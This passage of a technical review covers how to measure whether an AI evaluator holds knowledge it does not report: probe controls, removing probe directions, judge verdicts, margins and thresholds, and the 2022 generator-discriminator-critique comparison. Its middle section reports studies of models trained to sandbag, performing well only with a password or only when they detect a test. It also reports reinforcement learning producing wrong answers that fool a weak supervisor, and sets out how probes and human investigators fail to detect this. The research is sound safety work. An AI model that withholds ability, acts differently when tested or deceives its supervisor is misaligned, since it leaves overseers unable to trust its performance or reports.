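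**Probes of limited capacity.** Hewitt and Liang used random labels to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe could learn these random labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real parts of speech minus accuracy on the random ones.

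| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on real grammar and 21.6 points on nonsense. Shrinking it helped, as did using fewer training examples or penalising large weights. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, did not reliably help. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy is not enough to establish that the information is there, though it may still be.

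The random-label test needs some adjustment for evaluators. Memorising words helps a classifier on new text because words recur, but most question-answer pairs appear only once. If each pair gets its own random label, even the largest classifier will do no better than chance on new pairs. It makes more sense to assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as the writer or the source, and measure how well the discriminator learns them.

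Random labels are also hard to interpret when the discriminator is a whole language model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a pretrained model as the probe, which scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. A probe scores worse if it needs many examples or a complicated classifier to reach its accuracy, so the researcher does not have to find the right probe size by trial and error.

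If a separate model trained only on the text does as well as a probe trained on the evaluator's activations, the probe's score does not show that the evaluator holds any special knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations in their own task always contain enough information to identify the lie, so they expect monitors that read the text to beat their probes. They would prefer to test probes where the text does not reveal the answer.

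A baseline that uses only surface cues, such as length, position and formatting, should get the same training cases and held-out groups as the discriminator. Otherwise the discriminator may appear to have learned more than these cues simply because it had more examples of them.

### Information the model holds and information it uses

A discriminator can pass all these controls and still detect something that doesn't affect the evaluator's verdicts. For example, the activations might separate sound proofs from unsound ones while the verdict depends on how confident the writing seems. It would then be misleading to say that the evaluator recognised the flaw and approved the answer anyway. The gap in accuracy between the discriminator and the evaluator would still show that the same network can provide better judgements, but the team might need to deploy the discriminator to get them, because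 prompting the evaluator differently might not help.

A probe relies on a weighted combination of a model's activations, called its direction. To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, researchers often remove this direction from the activations and let the model continue. Maiya and colleagues did this at every layer in five models, and the F1 of the models' own verdicts changed by at most 0.03. They took this as evidence that the models did not use the features the probes had found, although they noted that several different directions might predict the label equally well.

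That caveat is serious because removing a probe's direction can leave nearly all of the information in place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed the first probe's direction from small models that tracked things such as the depth of nested brackets, then trained a new probe. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's.

Jiang explains this with activations that store the same fact twice. A researcher deletes the copy that a probe uses. The model's behaviour stays the same if it relies on the other copy, but its performance collapses if it relies on the deleted one, and in both cases it needs the fact and the fact is still in the activations. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the information. The small changes that Maiya and colleagues measured could come from judges that depend heavily on what the probes detected.

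A better test removes one direction after another until no linear probe can do better than chance. When Jiang did this, two pretrained models lost 0.71 and 0.89 of their relative accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 0.03. The deleted information was therefore essential, although it had looked unimportant. The method removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a copy could remain in the model in a more complicated form. The test would also be harder to run on a judge, because the soundness of a research proposal, unlike bracket depth, doesn't have an exact value at every point in a text.

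### Recovering abilities that models withhold

Leike's last premise concerns a model that could judge well but does not. Deliberately performing below one's ability is usually called sandbagging. Natural examples in which the model's true ability is known are rare, so researchers train models to underperform under certain conditions, then test whether someone who does not know those conditions can recover full performance.

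Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They distinguish exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but the prompt must not supply the ability itself, as a dictionary would in a translation test. The password meets this condition, so the researchers knew how well each model could perform.

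For code and mathematics, fine-tuning on a handful of good solutions recovered almost all of the performance, and a single solution often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full solution contains more information than a letter and is harder to memorise. A discriminator's labels are even less informative than a choice among four letters, so the multiple-choice result is a better guide than the code results to how many labelled cases a discriminator might need.

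One of their tasks, explaining why a piece of code was wrong, was close to evaluation. Fine-tuning on reference explanations never restored full performance on this task, probably because the models could not imitate those explanations well. Fine-tuning on text from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate brought performance close to the ceiling, which supports this explanation. Demonstrations from a weaker model generally left performance below the ceiling, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing any, worked only if the locked model already produced some good answers.

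Taylor and colleagues made the problem harder by having one team create the models and another try to find the sandbaggers. Two of the five models in the final game underperformed on purpose. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators. The investigators spent 160 person-hours on the task, without being allowed to train the models, and classified one of the five correctly. They called all three benign models sandbaggers and cleared Cedar, a sandbagger that underperformed on almost everything.

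Probes had given Cedar higher deception scores on many tests, but the investigators did not trust them enough. Some of the odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, also set off the probes. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work that found similar problems outside this game, with probes varying from model to model and generalising poorly across types of deception.

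Training worked much better. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task brought both sandbagging models up to at least their full performance on it. But detection remained difficult, because training also improved models that were not sandbagging. One benign model gained 10 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, and a model the investigators already knew to be honest gained as much on a different test. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train, the investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time. Taylor and colleagues concluded that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

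The size of an improvement can also mislead. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a set of computer security challenges, by 13 points. After training on one demonstration, it gained about 35 points. Presumably most of that was ordinary improvement, but an investigator without the password could not have distinguished it from ability Oak had been hiding. A judgement gap is ambiguous in the same way, because the evaluator may have been withholding its judgement or may not have been judging as well as it could with practice.

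Oak also shows how much the choice of training task matters. Cedar improved on most tests after training on nearly any one of them, while Oak hardly improved on the security challenges unless the training included one. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that training on one part of the locked material usually unlocked the rest, but training on material outside it was not very effective.

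*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) examines what happens in mathematics, science and programming when the supervisors are weaker than the model they are training. This is closer to the situation of people who cannot check the model's work. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* gives the share of true ability that each method recovered.

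| Training method | Share of ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | 85–94%, but 40% on mathematics with the weakest supervisor |
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost always failed |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |
| The same, with the weakest supervisor and a model able to tell training from deployment | 36% on mathematics, 60% on science |

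Reinforcement learning failed by itself because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor. Fine-tuning first stopped the model from habitually answering badly, so reinforcement learning then had some correct answers to reward. Using ten verified answers worked nearly as well as the full combination, which is encouraging for anyone who can get only a few expert labels. But these were worked answers, and ten yes-or-no labels would contain far less information.

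None of these recovery rates proves that training uncovered an ability instead of teaching it again. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, provide stronger evidence that the ability was still present, because they recovered it without changing the model's weights. They compared a model's activations when it performed well and badly, found the directions in which they differed, and set the activations along a few of those directions to their values from good performance. This recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models. The values are the same for every question, so they cannot supply any answers, and changes along random directions had no effect.

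This method needs examples of the same model performing well, which an investigator may not have. It also depends on the cause of the underperformance, because a direction found in models told to underperform did not work on models trained to underperform. The method failed to restore coherent text in one kind of model, which had a further defence that disrupted its activations on every pass. Researchers had trained or told every sandbagging model in these studies to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons may resist training more effectively.

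The drop to 36% and 60% is the most important result for estimating an evaluator's reliability. If an evaluator withholds its judgement on the labelled cases, a discriminator trained on enough of them has a good chance of exposing a large gap. But if it judges those cases honestly because they look like a test, and withholds its judgement only on ordinary work, the gap will be small, both accuracies will be high, and the estimate for ordinary work will be too high. More training on the same cases won't reveal the problem. A team can reduce the risk by mixing labelled cases into the evaluator's normal workload, with the same instructions, format and surrounding context, to make them as hard as possible to distinguish from ordinary work.

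## Taking the evaluator's own judgement

The judgement gap depends as much on the evaluator's own judgement as on the discriminator. Researchers measure that judgement by asking the model and counting its right answers, but the same model can score very differently depending on how they word the question and read the reply. A poor way of asking makes the gap look large regardless of what the discriminator has learned.

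### From a bare verdict to written reasoning

The least detailed judgement an evaluator can give is a single word, such as "yes" or "no", or "A" or "B" when it compares two answers. This verdict can be wrong because the evaluator cannot tell good answers from bad, or because it tends to give the same reply regardless of the case. The reply may also contain no verdict.

Judges that compare two answers often favour an answer because of its position. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, gave four small judges 534 pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the answers changed which one the judge preferred in 32% to 50% of pairs, depending on the judge. In the original order, the judges were right on 60–69% of the pairs where their preference was stable and on 47–51% of the others, which is about chance. Stronger judges flip less often. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the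 Measurement* (2026) reports a flip rate of 32% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 12–15% for several releases of the much stronger MiniMax.

Asking the judge in both orders removes a constant preference for one position only if the researcher averages scores rather than verdicts. For example, if the judge's score for answer A is +3 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, with positive numbers favouring A, the average is +1. This is the judge's preference for A without the 2-point advantage of coming first. If the judge gives only verdicts, two that disagree make a tie, and if ties count half, the result is no more accurate on average than asking once. Removing position bias can also expose another bias. In *Opening LLM Judges*, averaging raised mean accuracy over eight benchmarks from 57.7% to 62.5% but lowered it on the adversarial benchmark.

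The probability of "yes" shows how strongly the model leans towards a verdict. With a cut-off of 50%, it gives the same verdicts as the bare reply, so it helps only when someone compares probabilities or moves the cut-off. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had language models score answers from 1 to 9. They compared the most probable score with the average of all nine scores, weighted by probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time without written reasoning, using the average raised accuracy on one benchmark from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of that gain came from the 35% of pairs in which both answers had the same most probable score. The weighted average was right on 69% of those pairs.

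The margin is the difference between two scores inside the model. Before writing each token, or piece of text, a language model gives every possible token a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The margin is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no":

m = z(yes) − z(no)

If these are the only two replies allowed, the probability of "yes" is σ(m), so the margin ranks cases in the same order as that probability. The margin is more practical because other possible openings, such as "Sure", don't affect it, and because it still clearly distinguishes cases when the probability is close to 1. For example, margins of 10 and 12 both correspond to probabilities that round to 1.0000.

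Letting the model reason in writing before its verdict gives it more computation instead of a finer readout, but it can also make the margin useless. In *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), judges wrote out their reasoning and then decided whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. In 279 replies from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.99998, because the reasoning had already determined the verdict. A researcher who wants a graded score after reasoning can have the model reason several times and count how often each verdict comes up.

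The wording of the question matters too. Xu tested four judges on claims with conflicting evidence, using instructions that explained the "conflicting" label at length. When he cut these down to the label names and a short gloss, the share of such claims on which the judges wrongly picked a side rose by 15 to 38 percentage points. He then asked separately whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes in 29 of the 44 cases where it had wrongly picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly picked a side, they answered yes only 8% and 12% of the time. The verdicts alone would not have shown that the models could recognise the conflict.

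Judges can also write critiques, which raise problems of their own.

### A model that always answered yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows how much of a judgement gap can come from how the answer is read. The study used 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out for 20 topics. Each of the 600 arguments had a conclusion that followed from the premises and a foil, a false conclusion that differed by one change in meaning. Most foils reversed the claim. Others swapped two things. For example, if an application had built successfully and a module had passed as tested, the foil was that the module had built successfully and the application had passed as tested. The model read the premises and one of the 1,200 conclusions, and had to answer in one word whether the conclusion followed.

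Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. It also accepted another 503 foils generated by fixed rules, without a language model. Reversing the order of the two options made no difference.

Villuri and colleagues then trained linear probes on the model's activations for 29 of the patterns and tested them on the thirtieth, repeating this until each pattern had served as the test. The probes reached an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. They outperformed the model's replies by about 40 points, but this gap may not be evidence of concealment by the model.

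The margin, however, separated valid conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.887 without any training. The model outputs YES whenever the margin is positive. All 1,200 margins were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so it output YES every time. The researchers moved the threshold from zero to about 2.9, again fitting it on 29 patterns and testing on the thirtieth. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81% and cut the gap to about 9 points.

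A short calculation shows that 81% is about as much as any threshold could achieve here. The average margins for valid conclusions and foils were 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both sets of margins follow bell curves of equal width a distance *d* apart, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)  and  best accuracy on a balanced set = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 1.72, these come to 0.888 and 80.5%, very close to the measured values. The ranking was good enough for 81% all along, and the threshold at zero wasted it.

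| How the 0.6B model's judgement was taken | Accuracy | Gap to the probe (points) |
|---|---|---|
| YES or NO | 50.0% | 39.8 |
| Margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 8.8 |
| YES or NO after four worked examples | 81.4% | 8.4 |
| YES or NO after up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning | 90.2% | −0.4 |

The worked examples had much the same effect as the fitted threshold. They moved the average margin from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, while the order of the cases stayed broadly similar. Reasoning went further and closed the gap. However, the probe used activations from before any reasoning, so a discriminator trained on the model's state after reasoning might still have done better.

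The probe partly detected how plausible a conclusion sounded, regardless of the argument. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, because a negated conclusion often sounds implausible by itself. On foils that only swapped the roles of two things, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so it clearly depended on the argument in those cases.

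A fitted threshold is specific to its prompt. When it was reused with another wording, accuracy was 77–83% where the average margins were similar and 63–75% where they differed by about two standard deviations. The threshold also depends on the proportion of valid cases. The researchers got the same 81.0% without labels by placing the threshold at the median margin, which works because exactly half of the conclusions were valid. If 90 of 100 answers were good, a threshold at the median would reject 50 answers, including at least 40 good ones, so accuracy could not exceed 60%.

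### Three explanations for a useless verdict

When a model's verdicts are no better than chance, comparing the probe with the margin can help explain why. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons.

| Diagnosis | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Knowledge missing from the output | About 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
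| Knowledge absent | Low | Low | Neither |

The 0.6B model mostly had the wrong threshold. The remaining difference of about 0.08 in AUC between the probe and the margin suggests that some knowledge was also missing from the output.

One test of the threshold explanation varied the phrasing, the reply labels and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, and beyond about two standard deviations it was at chance. The margin's AUC changed much less. The explanation failed when the labels were arbitrary letters. In one case the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. The model could tell valid conclusions from foils but swapped the meanings of the letters, and changing the threshold cannot correct that error.

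A maze task tested whether the method could also show when a model lacked knowledge. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model must judge whether a proposed final position is correct. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct, and a classifier given only the position scored exactly 0.500. On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so the model had almost no knowledge to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

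The method therefore doesn't always produce a large gap. But "absent" means only that a linear probe found little in the model's activations before it answered. A model that wrote down the ant's position after every move might still get the long paths right.

### Larger models and freely written answers

The gap shrank quickly in larger models from the same family.

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
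|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model scores lower than the 4B model when it replies freely, mostly because of the format of its replies rather than its judgement. In 113 of its 1,200 replies, it wrote neither YES nor NO, and each of these counted as an error. It was right in 93.7% of the others.

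At 4B parameters, the probe was right on 95.0% of the conclusions and the model on 93.2%, so the gap had shrunk to less than 2 points. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the tasks were artificial, in English and had exact labels. The study is good evidence that a threshold can cause a 40-point gap, but not that it does so in the far larger models that now grade research and code.

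Larger judges can also be heavily biased towards approval, as the best ones in *Beyond Consensus* were. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, and its scores for good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width. A better threshold could then raise its accuracy on a balanced set from about 60% to about 70%. The remaining errors would come from the judge scoring some bad outputs above good ones. Checking the bell-curve assumption would require the judge's scores, not just its verdicts.

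Another advantage of asking for a verdict on a given conclusion is that the form of the answer can't give away a mistake, as it can when the model writes the conclusion itself. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict which were correct. A baseline using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete, did as well as the probes or better. With labels from two strong language models, the baseline reached an AUC of 0.947 for the 4B model, against 0.818 for the probe. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so their mistakes were easy to see from the text.

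The labels were also unreliable. A rule that counted matching keywords had marked 15.7% of the answers correct, but only 5.5% passed the stricter review. Because the rule partly measured surface features of the text, probes could predict its labels without detecting correctness, even on new argument patterns.

### How much reasoning changes a verdict

Most leading models can now reason before they answer, so the choice between a quick verdict and a reasoned one affects almost every comparison. The effect on accuracy can be large. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) switched the reasoning mode of small Qwen3 models on and off. Averaged over the benchmark's four kinds of question, reasoning raised the 4B model's accuracy by 10.5 points, while seven worked examples raised it by 4.5. On the reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 77% to 96%. On safety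 questions, accuracy was 95% with a written rubric and 88% with reasoning.

The benefit of reasoning depends on whether the judge has something to work out. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gains in mathematics and coding, and small or negative ones in safety and factual knowledge, where reasoning sometimes brought in irrelevant considerations. The result for mathematics was different in *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), where the judges were given the correct answer and mainly needed to compare it with the student's. On that task, 8 of the 13 small judges were more accurate when they answered at once. On general questions, 8 of the 13 did better with reasoning, and one judge went from 71% to 95% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

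More reasoning doesn't always help, even when a judge has plenty to check. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges 200 proofs with reference solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human graders on 84.0% of the proofs at both its default and high reasoning settings, though the high setting cost four times as much. The reasoning setting did make a large difference for GPT-OSS-120B.

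Some older results conflict with this. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that asking for a brief explanation before the score lowered accuracy in 30 of 40 cases when they used the weighted average. Most of their judges were small models, and none was trained to reason at length. The explanation committed the model to one line of thought, so the average lost the information about other scores it had nearly given, which had made the average useful.

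Reasoning can also shift the evaluator's threshold. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol judged recordings of AI agents using computers. When reasoning was raised from none to the maximum, its F1 for whether the agent had completed a step towards its goal rose from 67.8 to 94.3 out of 100, but its F1 for whether such a step was possible fell from 67.5 to 61.9. The judge marked fewer cases as impossible than human annotators did, and reasoning widened the gap. The annotators marked 15.3% of cases as impossible, while the judge marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% with the most. A team that lets its evaluator reason still needs to check the threshold.

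### Giving both sides comparable help

A discriminator trained on 600 labelled cases learns how to recognise a good answer, how common good answers are, how strict the labeller was and where to draw the line between good and bad. An evaluator that gets only a short prompt lacks this information, which will account for part of the gap in performance between the two. Maiya and colleagues, for example, compared probes with prompted judges. They averaged the judges' results over both answer orders but gave the judges none of the labels.

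In the earlier example with a gap of 16 points, the team could use the same 600 training cases to choose the prompt's wording, pick a few worked examples and fit a threshold. They could also let the evaluator reason before answering. If these changes raised the evaluator's accuracy from 62% to 73%, the gap would fall to 5 points. With a standard error of about 3 points, it would no longer be clear that the discriminator was better.

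The discriminator should get the same opportunities as the evaluator. If the evaluator reasons before judging, the team should also train a discriminator on cases that include that reasoning. Otherwise the evaluator may do better only because it had longer to work.

Fitted thresholds and worked examples use labelled cases, so an evaluator given either is no longer strictly giving its own judgement. The team should report its accuracy with and without this help. If the evaluator gives a plain yes or no in daily use, its reliability is the accuracy of those answers, which was 50% for the 0.6B model, however good its margins were. The accuracy with help shows whether the team can fix the problem by changing the prompt or the threshold, or needs the trained discriminator.

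## Comparing discrimination with written critiques

A researcher can ask an evaluator for a critique, a written statement of what is wrong with an answer, instead of a verdict. People can sometimes check a critique even when they could not have found the flaw. The method in this report began as a comparison with critiques. In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well the same model could generate answers, discriminate good answers from bad ones, and critique them. They called the differences between these abilities generator-discriminator-critique gaps.

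### How they scored the three abilities

Saunders and colleagues fine-tuned five language models of differing capability. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a short text, such as the setting of a story. Each model learned to write summaries, say whether a summary had flaws, and describe a flaw. Because each model learned all three skills, a gap in performance between them could not come from comparing a strong discriminator with a weak critic.

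The critiques were not the model's untrained judgement, however, because the critic had practised on examples written by people.

They scored the abilities as follows:

- **Generation:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination:** the model writes N answers, the discriminator picks the one it rates least likely to be flawed, and the score is the quality of that answer.
- **Critique:** the model writes N answers and a critique of each. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the score is the quality of the answer with the least severe valid criticism.

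All three scores are in the same units, so a researcher can subtract one from another. Saunders and colleagues mostly used N = 2. They measured quality by ratings from 1 to 7, by the share of answers in which people found no flaw, and by how often people preferred the chosen answer to another one.

Accuracy, though simpler, depends on the mix of good and bad answers, and larger models wrote fewer flawed summaries. Choosing the best of N answers requires only a ranking, so it also works for reward models that can only compare answers. It compares answers to the same question, whereas a discriminator could achieve good accuracy across different questions by recognising which ones are difficult. It also shows how much a training signal could improve a model's answers before anyone trains on that signal.

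### An example with two answers

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it writes two independent answers to each question. Both will be right 25% of the time, both wrong 25% of the time, and one right and one wrong 50% of the time. The choice matters only in the unequal pairs. A discriminator that picks the right answer in 80% of those pairs gives

0.25 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 65% correct

If critiques lead to the right choice in 70% of the unequal pairs, the chosen answer is right 0.25 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 60% of the time. The discriminator does 5 points better, and both methods improve on a single answer, which is right 50% of the time.

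More generally, if a fraction *p* of answers are correct and a method picks the right one in a fraction *q* of unequal pairs, then

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

gap = 2p(1 − p) × (q for the discriminator − q for the critiques)

Here *q* is the AUC for answers to the same question, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. But the gap still depends on the generator. If 90% of the answers were correct, only 18% of pairs would be unequal, and the same picking rates of 80% and 70% would produce a gap of 1.8 points instead of 5. Pairs are also less often unequal when questions differ in difficulty. If a model always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong, its two answers to any question are both right or both wrong, so choosing between them doesn't measure either ability.

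### What they found

Saunders and colleagues also used four synthetic tasks for which a program could check both the answers and the critiques.

| Task | What a critique had to identify | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | A flaw that people judged valid | Discrimination |
| 3-SAT: choosing true or false values to satisfy a logical formula | A part of the formula that the values fail to satisfy | Discrimination |
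| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
| RACE: answering multiple-choice questions about a passage | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Critique |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Critique, according to an appendix |

Except where a model could not do the task at all, both discrimination and critique did better than a single answer, as expected. The gap between the two may have shrunk as models grew on most synthetic tasks, but it tended to widen on RACE. On summaries, the discriminator's lead stayed roughly constant across model sizes.

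The constant lead is difficult to interpret because the larger models also wrote better summaries. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. If the two summaries in each pair were independent, a rise from 15% to 30% would increase the share of pairs with exactly one flawed summary from about 26% to 42%. A constant reported gap would then mean that the difference in picking rates had fallen by about two-fifths, so critiques could have been catching up.

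Using critiques to choose the best of four summaries was consistently better than using them to choose the best of two, but choosing the best of eight may have been worse than choosing the best of four. The results were noisy, and Saunders and colleagues took them as a sign that the critiques were not a robust discriminator.

### Why critiques sometimes won

A model that can point out a flaw should also be able to tell that the answer is flawed, so it is surprising that critiques sometimes outperformed discrimination. Saunders and colleagues' main explanation is that a person or program checked each critique against the truth before it counted, while nobody corrected the discriminator's scores. The critic could therefore guess at flaws without its wrong guesses doing much harm.

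A perfect checker makes this advantage easy to calculate. In a pair with one right and one wrong answer, only the wrong answer can receive a valid critique. If the critic identifies the error in a fraction *c* of wrong answers, the checker settles those pairs correctly and the others come down to chance:

q = c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

The critic needs to find the error only 40% of the time to reach the 70% in the example. Even pure guessing gives it an advantage. Suppose a RACE case contains two questions with four options each, and one of the two answers is wrong. A critic that randomly picks a question and then one of its three other options will be right one time in six. After checking, it will choose the better answer in 58% of unequal pairs without having read the passage.

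Saunders and colleagues expected this effect to become small in much larger models. They also proposed a fairer comparison in which the model itself, rather than a person or program, scores how helpful its critique is. They suspected that critiques would then fall behind discrimination on the synthetic tasks, but didn't test this. On summaries, the models' own helpfulness scores seemed to work about as well as human checks, though the results were again noisy. People made better choices when they saw eight critiques instead of one, but their choices still seemed to fall short of the discriminator's.

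Critiques can also outperform discrimination because they use more computation. Writing out a flaw gives the model a chance to reason, while the 2022 discriminator answered yes or no immediately. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), a model that writes N answers and then checks each one M times in writing produces N(1 + M) long pieces of text. With eight answers and four checks each, that is 40 pieces, whereas a discriminator needs only the eight answers and one quick pass over each. The 2025 study compares the two kinds of verification with equal computation, which the 2022 experiments did not do.

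### Honest and misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that some of the discriminator's lead on summaries may have come from recognising the styles of careless writers. Comparing two answers to the same question does not rule this out, because a model trained on many writers can imitate a different one in each answer. The synthetic tasks don't have this problem.

Another of their experiments makes style a less likely explanation. They paired each deliberately misleading summary with an honest one by the same writer, then measured how often a model picked the honest one. As a discriminator, the model chose the summary it rated less likely to be flawed. To choose using critiques, it wrote several about each summary and picked the summary whose highest-scoring critique had the lower helpfulness score.

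Writing more critiques raised the helpfulness scores, but they never matched the discriminator and seemed to be levelling off below it. The critiques no longer had the advantage of being checked by a person. Each pair had a single author, so the discriminator could not have done better just by recognising the more careful writer, though it might have learned to recognise deliberately misleading writing.

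The result does not prove that the model detected flaws it could not describe. Helpfulness is different from severity, and the score may have favoured minor complaints. In one published sample, a critique pointing out that "principals" should be "principles" scored 0.73 out of 1 for helpfulness. A summary with a spelling mistake could therefore lose to one that misled the reader. Saunders and colleagues thought training a model to predict severity would help.

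### The ground truth they assumed

Saunders and colleagues state that their definitions assume access to ground truth for both the answers and the critiques. For summaries, people supplied the ground truth, and they often missed flaws. When two people compared critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time.

Critiques could be better than discrimination if people systematically overlook one kind of flaw. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. A discriminator trained on human labels would learn that the vulnerable code is safe. A critic might still point out the vulnerability if it had learned what people can verify once someone shows it to them, but it would appear to be wrong when measured against the human labels.

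They suggested relaxing the assumption through sandwiching, in which more knowledgeable people would label data for the discriminator, while less knowledgeable people would judge answers with help from a critic trained only on labels from people like themselves. They also recommended studying the gaps on problems with known answers, because they did not expect anyone to know how good the generator or discriminator was on truly difficult tasks.

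Critiques would still be necessary even if a discriminator had excellent labels. Saunders and colleagues argue that a process people can follow is safer to train on than a score that predicts outcomes, because it is hard to know how the score will behave on new kinds of work.

### Was the gap large or small?

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), which announced the study, interpreted the gap as a sign that models know about some problems they "can't or don't articulate". Six months later, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike emphasised the gap's small size, which he found reassuring. He argued that if hidden knowledge were a large problem, his team should have found it easier to demonstrate in toy tasks and in a code dataset made for the purpose. He still worried that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

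Finding no gap between discrimination and critique in code is weak evidence without the accuracy on each task, because models of that period may have been poor at both. When OpenAI researchers later trained discriminators to recognise tampered code, the small ones performed poorly.

In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described a simpler version of the comparison that uses planted flaws. Researchers train a discriminator to tell original answers from altered ones and record its accuracy. They then ask the model for critiques and count how often it mentions the planted flaw. Leike compared the two rates directly and said a large gap would be very worrying.

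But discrimination accuracy and the rate at which critiques name the planted flaw are on different scales. On a balanced set, a discriminator that guesses will be right 50% of the time, while a critic that guesses will almost never name the flaw. Suppose the discriminator is 80% accurate and the critic names the flaw in 60% of altered answers, an apparent gap of 20 points. If researchers treat an answer as altered only when the critique names the planted flaw, they will classify 60% of the altered answers and all of the originals correctly, which is also 80% overall. This conversion favors the critic because it assumes a perfect checker, but subtracting the raw numbers is unfair to the critic.

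Leike also said in the interview that this test could work without ground truth. Daniel Filan, the host, objected that a discriminator might learn only what seems like a problem. Leike replied that researchers can check why the altered version is worse, which is easier than finding the flaw. He conceded that he probably shouldn't call the result ground truth. The method still relies on a person or program to confirm that the flaw is real, though nobody has to find it unaided.

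### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Little work published in 2025 and 2026 repeats the 2022 comparison by training a discriminator and a critic from the same current model and scoring both on the same cases. Researchers more often compare a model's verdict with the reasons it gives in the same reply. Recchia and colleagues note that even this comparison has received far less attention than whether verdicts are correct.

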